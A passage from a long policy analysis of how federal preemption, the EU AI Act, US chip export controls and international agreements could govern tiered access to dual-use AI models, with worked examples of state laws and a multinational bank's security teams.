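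None of these bills sets tiers, so whether a state access rule survives depends on how each bill describes the laws it displaces. Suppose one state bars developers from training models on data about dangerous viruses, and another requires an identity check before a hosted model writes exploits. A broad moratorium would displace both rules and let developers decide who gets access. The June draft would displace the first, because choosing training data is part of developing a model, but would probably leave the second, which concerns deployment. Section 9(b) would leave both in place, since neither is about disclosure, audits or incident reports.

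The distinction between development and deployment is less clear for some rules. If a developer could obey the second state's rule only by training the model to refuse, the developer could argue that the state was regulating development. A state legislature can reduce that risk by stating that filters and account checks are enough to comply.

### Choosing the subject and the people covered

A preemption clause should name the state duties it displaces precisely enough that a developer can tell which ones still apply. Section 9(b) does this fairly well by listing three areas, but it never defines "new". Consider Illinois's annual audits, which the state enacted in 2026 and which begin in 2028. A court could read the word in at least three ways:

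- If "new" means enacted after the federal law, the audits survive.
- If it means going beyond the federal duties, the audits survive only to the extent that they match the federal ones.
- If it means not yet in effect when the federal law passes, the audits could fall, while California's reporting duties, already in force, survive.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act describes the clause as aimed at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. This suggests the sponsors wanted to displace existing duties, and section 9(b) does forbid states to "adopt or enforce" the laws it covers. But a court need not follow a summary when it interprets the statute. The drafter could avoid the dispute by replacing "new" with a date or a list of the state provisions to be preempted.

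The clause should also displace state duties only for developers that owe a matching federal duty. Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal duties apply to developers whose models used more than 10^26 operations in training, and the heavier ones only to developers that also meet revenue and spending thresholds. But section 9 defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns a model for their own use or someone else's.

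Suppose a laboratory of 20 people trains a small model that designs proteins, and the state wants it to report any theft of the weights. Section 9(b) would seem to forbid the state from requiring this, because the clause's incident-reporting category covers any AI model, yet the laboratory would have no federal duty to report the theft. The state would have a better argument for requiring the laboratory to disclose its safety practices. The disclosure category covers only "catastrophic risks", which the bill defines as risks from frontier models, so a disclosure duty for a smaller model may fall outside the clause.

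This gap could widen, because the bill lets the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If more efficient training produced dangerous models below the threshold, the agency could not bring them under the federal duties.

### Savings clauses

Section 9(c) leaves states free to regulate how deployers and users use AI systems, as long as the state imposes no duties on developers concerning a model's development, training, evaluation or release. Such a clause is sensible when it lets a city restrict its own police, but it could also let a state undermine a federal access tier by requiring everyone who asks a model for exploits to hold a state licence. That requirement would look like a rule on use because it binds the user rather than the developer, but it would determine who gets access. A drafter who wants national tiers should let states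 regulate what people do with a model but not who may access it.

A savings clause should also mention common-law liability. The June draft expressly preserved common-law remedies, while the FRONTIER Act preserves "generally applicable laws" without mentioning those remedies. A court would probably treat ordinary negligence law as generally applicable. But in its Roundup decision in June, the Supreme Court treated a jury verdict as a state requirement, so a developer could argue that a verdict for failing to disclose a risk imposes a new duty. Adding "including liability under common law" would make that argument much harder.

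### Expiry, disputes and an agency that does nothing

An expiry date forces Congress to reconsider a clause that may have become outdated. At the December panel, Fiefia objected that even three years is "a lifetime in AI", while companies want a longer period so they can plan. For access tiers, a drafter can avoid choosing one date for everything by having preemption for each capability last only as long as its federal tier. If the agency stopped restricting a capability because everyone already had it, preemption for that capability would end too.

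The FRONTIER Act does not designate anyone to decide whether a state law falls under section 9(b). Courts would therefore decide whenever a developer challenged a state law or contested a state penalty, and courts in different states could disagree for years. A federal agency could decide faster but might favor its own rules or the industry. A better procedure would require the agency to publish an opinion by a short deadline, then let either side ask a federal court to decide the question afresh. The statute should also specify which rule applies in the meantime.

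The most serious omission concerns an agency that does nothing. Suppose the FRONTIER Act became law on July 1, 2027. States would lose their power that day, but large developers would have until July 2028 to publish safety frameworks and hire their first compliance auditors. Two other parts of the federal system could be delayed much longer:

- Developers would report incidents through a system that the Under Secretary must set up within 180 days. If it never appeared, they would have no official way to report.
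- Very large developers would need a licensed outside body to assess whether their safety measures are adequate, but only from a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. If nobody got a licence, that duty would never begin.

State enforcement could stall as well. The bill lets state attorneys general who have opted in to receive reports sue developers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. They would opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write. A state could argue that its right to opt in doesn't depend on those regulations, but it might have to win that argument in court first.

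A simple remedy is to preempt each state duty only after the matching federal duty takes effect, and to restore the state's power if the agency misses a deadline by more than a set period.

### Four state laws under five clauses

These choices are easier to compare using examples. Suppose four states pass one law each:

- Developers must publish a safety report every year.
- Anyone who uses a model to write exploits must hold a state licence.
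- Developers may not supply biological design models to unverified users.
- Developers must give hospitals access to models for defensive security work.

The hypothetical moratorium below stops states from enforcing any law on AI models or their use and adds no federal rules. Section 9(b) is the clause as introduced.

The other three columns are based on a hypothetical in which Congress has created federal tiers. Developers must publish a safety report every two years, and anyone who passes a federal check may use models to write exploits. Low-risk biological design models are open to everyone, while the rest require verification. Developers may, but need not, give defensive access to hospitals that pass a federal check. The ceiling bars states from adding to or changing any of these rules, while the floor preserves state laws that are "more protective". Under conflict-only preemption, Congress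 writes no preemption clause.

| State law | Moratorium | Section 9(b) | Ceiling | Floor | Conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly safety report | Blocked, with no federal report | Blocked if the duty is "new" | Blocked, leaving the two-year report | Survives | Survives, because a developer can file both |
| Licence to write exploits | Blocked, leaving only developers' vetting | Survives, because it binds users | Blocked, because the federal check is enough | Unclear | Probably survives, unless Congress guaranteed access |
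| Ban on supplying unverified users | Blocked, leaving the choice to developers | Survives, because user checks are not a listed subject | Blocked for low-risk models | Unclear for low-risk models | Probably survives, because developers can check everyone |
| Defensive access for hospitals | Blocked, leaving the choice to developers | Survives, unless an emergency order forbids it | Blocked, because federal law leaves the choice to developers | Unclear | Probably survives for hospitals that pass the federal check |

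The table shows that a moratorium can take protection away from defenders. It blocks the hospital law even though that law restricts nobody's access.

Section 9(b) displaces state rules on safety reports but not state rules on access. The case for national rules is stronger for access, because differences between states cause far more trouble there than they do for reports. But Congress should not displace state access rules until it has its own tiers, and the bill has none, so it is right to leave those rules alone for now. If Congress later adds federal tiers, keeping the same clause would be a mistake.

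Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, proposed at the December panel that Congress match the strongest state protections and let ordinary conflict preemption resolve direct conflicts between federal and state rules. That works well for reports, because a developer can comply with several reporting rules at once, but less well for exploits. A tester can comply with both the federal check and the state licence requirement, so a court might find no conflict and leave qualified defenders without access until they got the licence.

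Even the hospital law could be preempted without an express clause. If Congress deliberately left developers a choice about hospital access, a developer could rely on *Geier*, in which the Supreme Court barred a lawsuit that would have removed carmakers' choice among safety devices.

### Why "more protective" is hard to define

A federal floor is easy to apply when stricter rules always protect people more. A state minimum wage above the federal one, for example, protects workers' pay better. But people also use dual-use capabilities to protect themselves, so a stricter rule on access can keep out both attackers and defenders.

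In an invented example, the federal check admits 1,000 defenders and 10 attackers in one state, and the state's licence for writing exploits reduces these to 700 and 5. Like any stricter check, the licence is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Because it excludes 300 defenders and five attackers, the average attacker would have to do more than 60 times as much harm as the average defender prevents. If the five excluded attackers can get the same help from an open-weight model, the licence shuts out the defenders without protecting anyone.

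A judge can't find that ratio in the statute, and the ratio changes over time. The licence might do more good than harm while the model is far ahead of freely available ones, but be harmful on balance six months later. A ruling that the law is "more protective" could be out of date before an appeal ended.

Opposite state laws can also meet the same test, because each state can describe its law as the more protective one. A state that excludes small hospitals from a model can argue that this leaves fewer accounts worth stealing, while a state that requires access for them can argue that access helps them find flaws in their systems. A developer would then face contradictory state rules under a clause that was supposed to set a national minimum.

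The two published descriptions of Trahan's outline give different tests for which state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast reports that laws "more protective than the bill" would survive, while Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, describe the outline as preempting only "less stringent" ones. Stringency is easier to judge than protectiveness because a court can compare the requirements without predicting their effects. But a stringency test would preserve the exploit licence even if the licence left hospitals worse off.

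A federal floor usually suits disclosure rules better, but there are exceptions. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer delay its public report on a model if it deploys the model confidentially for security reasons and sends the report to the Under Secretary first. A state law requiring immediate publication would be stricter, but it might alert attackers to a new capability while the first defenders were still repairing their software.

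### Three drafting answers

The first answer is to define "more protective" so that it excludes rules that deny defenders access. A state rule would qualify only if it reduced misuse without denying or delaying access for anyone the federal tier admits. A duty to cut off stolen accounts within an hour would probably pass. The exploit licence would fail because it delays qualified testers, and the biological ban would fail for low-risk models. The hospital law would pass only if a court accepted that preventing attacks on hospitals reduces misuse. The test is clear enough for most cases, but it leaves states little room to restrict access more than the federal rules do.

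A second answer is to have experts weigh each state rule's effects. The state would submit its evidence, and a federal body would have 60 days to decide whether the rule did more good than harm. This could save a good licence that the first definition would reject. But there is little evidence on how many applicants are attackers, so the experts would often be guessing, and an administration that opposed state AI laws could reject every rule.

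The third answer is to use a floor for disclosure, audits and incident reports, and a ceiling for access. This seems best because a judge then doesn't have to weigh attackers against defenders. A short version might read:

1. A state may require developers to disclose, audit or report more than this act does, but may not require publication during a confidential release that the act permits.
2. Once a federal tier for a capability is in force, a state may not deny or delay access for anyone the tier admits, or require access for anyone it excludes.
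3. Paragraph 2 covers licences for users as well as duties on developers. It does not affect state rules on what people do with a model, generally applicable laws, or liability under common law.
4. Each tier lasts two years unless the agency renews it using new evidence. Paragraph 2 stops applying if the tier lapses or the agency is more than 60 days late with a required decision.
5. The agency must answer a state's objection to a tier within 30 days. The state may then ask a federal court to decide, and the tier applies until the court rules.

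Under this clause, the yearly report survives. The exploit licence applies only until a federal tier takes effect. The ban on supplying biological models to unverified users survives where the federal tier also requires verification, but not for low-risk models. The hospital law survives for any hospital that passes the federal check, provided Congress makes clear that it didn't mean to protect the developer's choice.

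An agency hostile to regulation could adopt a tier that admits everyone, simply to block state rules. Congress can reduce this risk by requiring the agency to publish tests and reasons for every tier, so that a court can strike down any tier that lacks supporting evidence. If the evidence shows that a capability is safe to open, the states have to accept the result even if they disagree.

A state might also require every penetration tester to hold a professional licence, whether or not the tester uses AI. This would delay access for some testers whom the federal tier admits, but it should count as a generally applicable law. The court should ask whether the state enforces the rule against people who do the same work with older tools. If the state enforces the rule only against users of AI models, it is in effect an access restriction.

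The clause also leaves a gap when someone steals the account of a federally approved firm and the agency ignores the state's warning. The state can prosecute the thief, but paragraph 2 stops it from ordering the developer to close the account. Congress could let a state attorney general ask a federal judge to suspend a named account for up to 14 days. A mistaken suspension could lock an honest firm out for two weeks, but that is a reasonable risk because the order would not affect any other account in the tier.

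The fourth paragraph will probably be the hardest to get through Congress. Developers will object that a late federal decision could suddenly expose them to 50 sets of state rules. That would be disruptive, but the risk gives the companies that most want a national standard a strong reason to press the agency to meet its deadlines.

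## Applying access tiers across countries

A federal statute on access tiers could stop Illinois from requiring a license to ask a model for exploits, but it couldn't stop Germany from doing so, because preemption works only within one country's legal system. To apply a tier abroad, a developer can write conditions into its contracts, a government can control exports, or several governments can agree on a common rule.

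### Contracts

A contract binds every customer who signs it, wherever they are, and a developer can change its terms without waiting for a legislature. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that the company's terms already prohibited use in some regions for legal, regulatory and security reasons. In September 2025, Anthropic extended the ban to companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in those regions, which include China and Russia. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*, Chinese firms had been getting around the earlier rule through subsidiaries in other countries, particularly Singapore. Anthropic expected the change to cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

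The ownership test is easy to apply, but a company with a 49% Chinese shareholder passes it even if that shareholder makes the decisions. People in China can also reach American chatbots through a VPN, which hides a user's location, or use capable Chinese models instead.

Contracts are also hard to enforce against governments. OpenAI requires customers in its trusted-access programme to cover third parties' claims, without a cap, if someone misuses their approved credentials, but it exempts government bodies that can't legally agree to this. A foreign government could also order a company in its territory to hand over its access, regardless of the contract. Anthropic can refuse an applicant because of that risk, but it has little recourse once a government has given the order.

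### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the closest foreign equivalent to a preemptive federal statute. It is a regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states, and courts must set aside national laws that conflict with it. According to its opening recital, the act is meant to prevent member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it allows them to. It therefore works much like ceiling preemption for the subjects it covers.

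The act harmonizes the list of banned practices, the duties for high-risk systems such as hiring software, and the rules for general-purpose models. It leaves several decisions to the member states:

- They choose the national authorities that supervise most AI systems, and set many of the penalties within limits in the act.
- They may protect workers more strictly when employers use AI.
- They decide whether police may use live facial recognition in public for the narrow purposes the act permits, and may forbid it.

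The last two are mostly use controls, so the EU divides power roughly as the earlier sections recommended that Congress do, with common rules for suppliers and local rules for some users.

The act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and models that a laboratory develops and uses solely for scientific research. A university's model for designing viruses could therefore fall outside the act, although biosecurity researchers worry most about this kind of tool. A general-purpose model isn't exempt just because an army is one of its customers.

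Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has imposed duties on developers that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. They must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also document the model, but developers of open-weight models under free licences are exempt from much of this requirement. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which the act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of those models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

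Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review them.

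None of these duties specifies who may use a model. The closest is the duty to reduce systemic risk, which a developer may meet with access tiers. One example in the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is limiting API access to vetted users. The Commission can also restrict a model, which could have a similar effect if the developer were still allowed to supply hospitals but not the public.

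The Commission can use these powers to evaluate a model on the EU market or to keep one out of Europe, but the act does not oblige an American company to sell its newest model to a European bank. It is also unclear whether Germany could require a licence to request exploits. Germany could defend such a rule as a matter of national security, which the act leaves to member states, while a developer could call it an additional restriction on a general-purpose model.

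### Export controls as country tiers

Under American export controls, whether a shipment needs a license depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. The strictest treatment applies to Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Under US export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export unless that person is a permanent resident or has refugee status or asylum. A company can therefore treat two foreign engineers in the same office differently because one has a green card.

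In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to turn this system into explicit tiers for AI. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries for advanced chips. The rule measured quantities in total processing performance (TPP), the Commerce Department's unit of computing power. The last column below assumes that 12 million TPP equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, an estimate that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes to TechCrunch.

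| Group | Treatment of advanced chips | Approximate H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| United States and 18 allies, including Germany and Japan | No limit for most recipients | Unlimited |
| Most other countries, including India and Singapore | 790 million TPP per country by default, and up to twice that with security commitments | 50,000, or up to 100,000 |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | License applications normally refused | None |

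The same rule controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that exporting them anywhere would have required a license or an exemption. Officials would normally have approved licenses for the 18 allies and refused them for everyone else. The control did not apply to open-weight models, since anyone could already download them.

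The Commerce Department never enforced the tiers. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff to ignore it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The department formally rescinded the rule only in a new interim rule, released on November 16, 2026, and scheduled to take effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the control on model weights among the provisions that the interim rule removes. American law no longer has a standing list of countries whose people may receive closed models, although the government can still order an individual company to obtain a license.

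### The November 2026 rule on renting chips

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Chinese companies could not buy the best chips but appeared able to get around the controls by renting time on those chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips.

Under the November rule, an exporter needs a license if it knows that chips are going to a data center that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in the embargoed countries or Macau, or to their subsidiaries elsewhere. A data center that already has the chips needs permission before it starts providing such access. A foreign data center must be able to tell its suppliers who owns its customers, and suppliers must treat a refusal as a warning sign.

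The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any purpose. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Singapore, previously in a middle tier that was never enforced, is now one of five countries with their own license requirement.

The rule concerns computing power, but it can affect who uses a hosted model. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule could also apply when a data center's permitted customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A developer serving models from rented servers in Malaysia may therefore have to tell the data center about its own customers.

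WilmerHale also doubts that the department has legal authority for all of this, because Congress has not passed the remote access bill that the department had supported. The department now claims that many of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, although it used to treat cloud computing as outside its rules.

If courts accept the new rule, the Commerce Department will have a slightly better argument for controlling access to hosted models. The rule treats a data center's change of customers as a new transfer of its chips. But when someone in Frankfurt sends a prompt to a server in Virginia, no chips change use abroad, so the department would still need a different legal theory to control that prompt.

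The threshold is also too high to stop misuse of an open-weight model. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Thirteen H100 chips can hold it, and two standard servers contain 16. The 750 chips that the rule allows without a license could run more than 40 copies. The threshold makes more sense as a limit on training powerful models, which takes thousands of chips.

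A country tier is also only as strict as the licensing decisions made under it. Lau and colleagues report that by May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then. Commerce now requires a license before a foreign data center rents out the equivalent of about 750 chips. Enforcement has been slow. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company accused of helping China get restricted chips, before handing the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies only in November 2026.

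### Who has obtained access abroad

Almost all of Project Glasswing's first 50 or so partners were American. By May, governments and banks elsewhere were asking for Mythos Preview, and whether they got it depended partly on diplomacy. Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* reported that three Japanese banks got access after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister, while Anthropic turned down EU regulators. Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană cere acces la Inteligenţa Artificială avansată* reported that Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, wanted every institution to have the model so that competition would be fair, and that OpenAI offered the EU GPT‑5.5‑Cyber in May.

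OpenAI also has a separate programme for governments. DigitalToday reports that in May the company announced South Korea and Japan as the next partners, after the United States and Canada, and promised wider access than Glasswing offers.

Glasswing's June expansion covered more than 15 countries, which Anthropic didn't name. Goel's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos* relays a Financial Times list of 14: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The newspaper also named NATO, the payments network SWIFT and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Singapore was not on the list, though the list was incomplete.

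ENISA's case shows that an invitation may not bring immediate access. On June 1 the Commission confirmed only that Anthropic had invited ENISA to join, according to AFP's *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New Participants* (2026). Other reports said the agency already had access that month. Months of talks over the type and scope of access followed, and the June ban on foreign nationals complicated them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice president, raised the ban with the Trump administration. She believes Europe should rely less on foreign suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026).

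The Commission announced on September 10 that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA didn't get. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) cites an unnamed source saying the UK's AI Security Institute had not received Mythos 5.1 either.

| | Reported access | Most recent public position |
|---|---|---|
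| EU | ENISA, plus organizations in several member states | ENISA testing Mythos 5 and GPT‑6 Astra in September, without Mythos 5.1 |
| UK | The AI Security Institute, an early tester of Mythos | Reported without Mythos 5.1 in September, but published tests of GPT‑6.2 Astra in December |
| Japan | Three banks in May, more organizations in June | A partner in OpenAI's government programme since May |
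| India | Organizations in the June expansion | The same June report |

BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports ENISA's tests of Astra. Anthropic's October terms placed existing Glasswing members in its new tiers with Mythos 5.1. As written, this should include foreign members.

Some critics objected to the secrecy more than to the delays. Justin Beals, who runs the security startup Strike Graph, said of the June expansion that "opacity is not a security strategy" and that approved organizations become valuable targets (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026)). Secrecy makes those organizations harder for attackers to identify, but Anthropic could publish its criteria without naming them.

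### A bank in New York, Frankfurt and Singapore

Suppose an American bank has security teams in New York, Frankfurt and Singapore. All three want to write exploits to test the bank's own systems, so they need Anthropic's Red Team Access. The published requirements leave several places where their access could split:

| Check | How one office could end up with different access |
|---|---|
| Account | Approval covers one Claude organization, so an office with a separate account must apply for itself |
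| Ownership | A Singapore joint venture would fail if Chinese firms owned more than half of it |
| Security program | Each office may fall under a different regulator and hold different documents |
| Authority over the target | A manager in New York may have no power to approve an attack on a German subsidiary's systems |
| Background checks | German employment law may not permit a check that is routine in New York |
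| Legal environment | Anthropic could decide that one country's government is too likely to compel access |
| Stored conversations | Frankfurt's records may include personal data that EU law lets the bank send abroad only under conditions |
| Nationality | Another order against foreign nationals could remove a German tester in New York but not an American in Frankfurt |

The bank can avoid some of these splits by putting all three teams in one Claude organization and submitting one application. But the teams would then share the tier's 75 seats, and on Anthropic's developer console every administrator takes one. If the teams have 30, 25 and 25 members, at least five people would not get a seat.

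The bank would have enough seats if it applied as three separate organizations, but it would need three approvals. If each application had an independent 90% chance of approval, the bank would get all three about 73% of the time. A rejected Frankfurt team might ask New York to run the model for it. If Frankfurt is a separate company, it is unclear whether this counts as the bank's internal work or as service to a customer, which requires another approval.

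Exploits can also raise export-control problems. EU law controls some software for delivering and directing tools that break into computers. If the Frankfurt team builds such software and sends it to Singapore, the team may need a licence even though every tester has the same access to Claude. The November chip rule matters much less because Anthropic, not the bank, arranges the servers.

The split is larger if the bank wants to test the system it uses to transfer money to other banks. Help Net Security lists interbank transfer infrastructure among the high-risk systems for which Anthropic created Specialized Access. The US government takes part in the reviews for that access, and they have no deadline, so the teams could wait months and get decisions at different times. Anthropic said in October that it was working with the government to make more organizations eligible, in the United States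 and abroad.

A better process would assess the bank once and attach local conditions to each office. Anthropic would verify the parent company, the team and its security controls together, then ask each office only for proof that it is allowed to test its own systems. If one government objected, only the office in that country would lose access. The bank should still be able to send that office finished repairs.

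### Mutual recognition of vetting

Under mutual recognition, an organization that passes vetting in one country would qualify in others. The Frankfurt team could show a German approval to an American developer instead of proving its identity and competence again. Recognition would also help small companies that can't afford several applications.

One objection to countries accepting each other's approvals is that attackers will apply wherever the check is weakest. Suppose, for illustration, that the American check admits 5% of malicious applicants and another country's admits 20%. Informed attackers would apply in the other country, and the American check would then offer little protection.

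But recognizing a weaker check adds little risk when both countries already have access to the same model, because malicious users could already get in through that check and exploits cross national borders as easily as state ones. Recognition also saves legitimate users a good deal of work in this case. It is much more dangerous when it opens a model to a country that had no access before, because the share of malicious applicants who get through could then rise fourfold.

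Governments have tried something similar for security products through the Common Criteria arrangement, which lets a laboratory in one member country certify a product for all of the roughly 30 members. Since 2014, members have largely limited recognition to basic evaluations and jointly written standards. Governments that wanted more demanding certificates did not trust every other member's laboratories to issue them.

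Countries could recognize each other's checks on identity, company ownership and professional certificates when granting tiered access. For defensive tiers such as Defense Access, they could accept each other's full approvals. Developers would still decide whether a team may use their models to attack critical infrastructure. Countries would also have to tell each other within hours when they withdraw an approval. Otherwise, a firm suspended in Germany could keep working under its Singapore approval.

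Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a simpler idea from the abandoned January 2025 rule, a "universal" authorization that would have let an approved company build data centers in most of the world without a new license for each. In return, the company would have had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries. A universal approval for the bank's three teams would work similarly. The US government alone would make the decision, so the company would not depend on the weakest of several checks, but other countries would have to accept Washington's judgement and could lose access whenever that judgement changed.

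Powerful open-weight models from abroad make recognition less valuable. If a free model can write the same exploits, it no longer matters much which countries accept the bank's approval, and the bank might save time by running that model. Recognition would still help with closed models that are more capable than the open ones.

### Shared thresholds

Governments could also agree on when a model needs restrictions and leave each country to vet its own users. They don't currently agree even on a threshold for computing power. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below the 10^26 threshold in the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

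A shared threshold based on tested abilities would be more useful, but each government would need to trust the tests. The US government classifies its cyber test, so ENISA can't repeat it, and US officials might not accept a European result that cleared a model they considered dangerous. The governments could share the test with a few officials in each country who hold security clearances, and publish which ability it measures. Even then, a shared threshold would determine only which models need tiers, and the bank might still face three different checks.

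This approach works best for dealing with foreign open-weight models, because a threshold can also determine when to lift a restriction. Governments could regularly test the best freely available model from any country. Once that model had an ability that a tier restricted, governments would have to show that keeping the tier still prevented more harm than it caused.

### Treaties

A treaty could in principle go furthest, because it could cover the release of weights before anyone downloads them. The closest existing agreement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, suggests some problems a treaty could face. It is not legally binding. Its 42 members agree by consensus on lists of military and dual-use goods to control, then apply the lists through their own laws. The members include Russia but not China.

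In 2013 the members added certain software for delivering and controlling hacking tools. Security researchers complained that the wording could also cover ordinary work on software flaws, much as a crude filter blocks a tester's legitimate requests. The members did not add exemptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks until 2017. An AI treaty that took that long to correct a mistake would be useless for a capability that freely available models match within months. An AI treaty should therefore set the procedure and let a technical body update the list of restricted capabilities.

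A treaty without China would leave out Alibaba and DeepSeek, which publish some of the strongest open-weight models. Semafor reported that AI safety was on the agenda for a summit between Trump and Xi, but discussing safety is far short of agreeing to restrict weights. Europe has an alternative to American suppliers. The French company Mistral was in talks with European banks about a cybersecurity model while Anthropic was refusing EU regulators access.

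Countries that can't get the best closed models have little reason to help restrict open ones. A treaty would have to offer them something, much as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty promises civilian nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. Members could agree to test models before publishing their weights and to withhold the weights of models with the most dangerous abilities. In return, their hospitals, banks and security agencies would get access to restricted models on published terms.

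Foreign governments would accept that bargain only if the access were dependable, and after June 2026 they have reason to doubt that it would be. The United States would need to promise not to withdraw a vetted foreign defender's access without evidence against that defender or the model. It would also need to provide a fast review of any withdrawal and let the defender take part in it.
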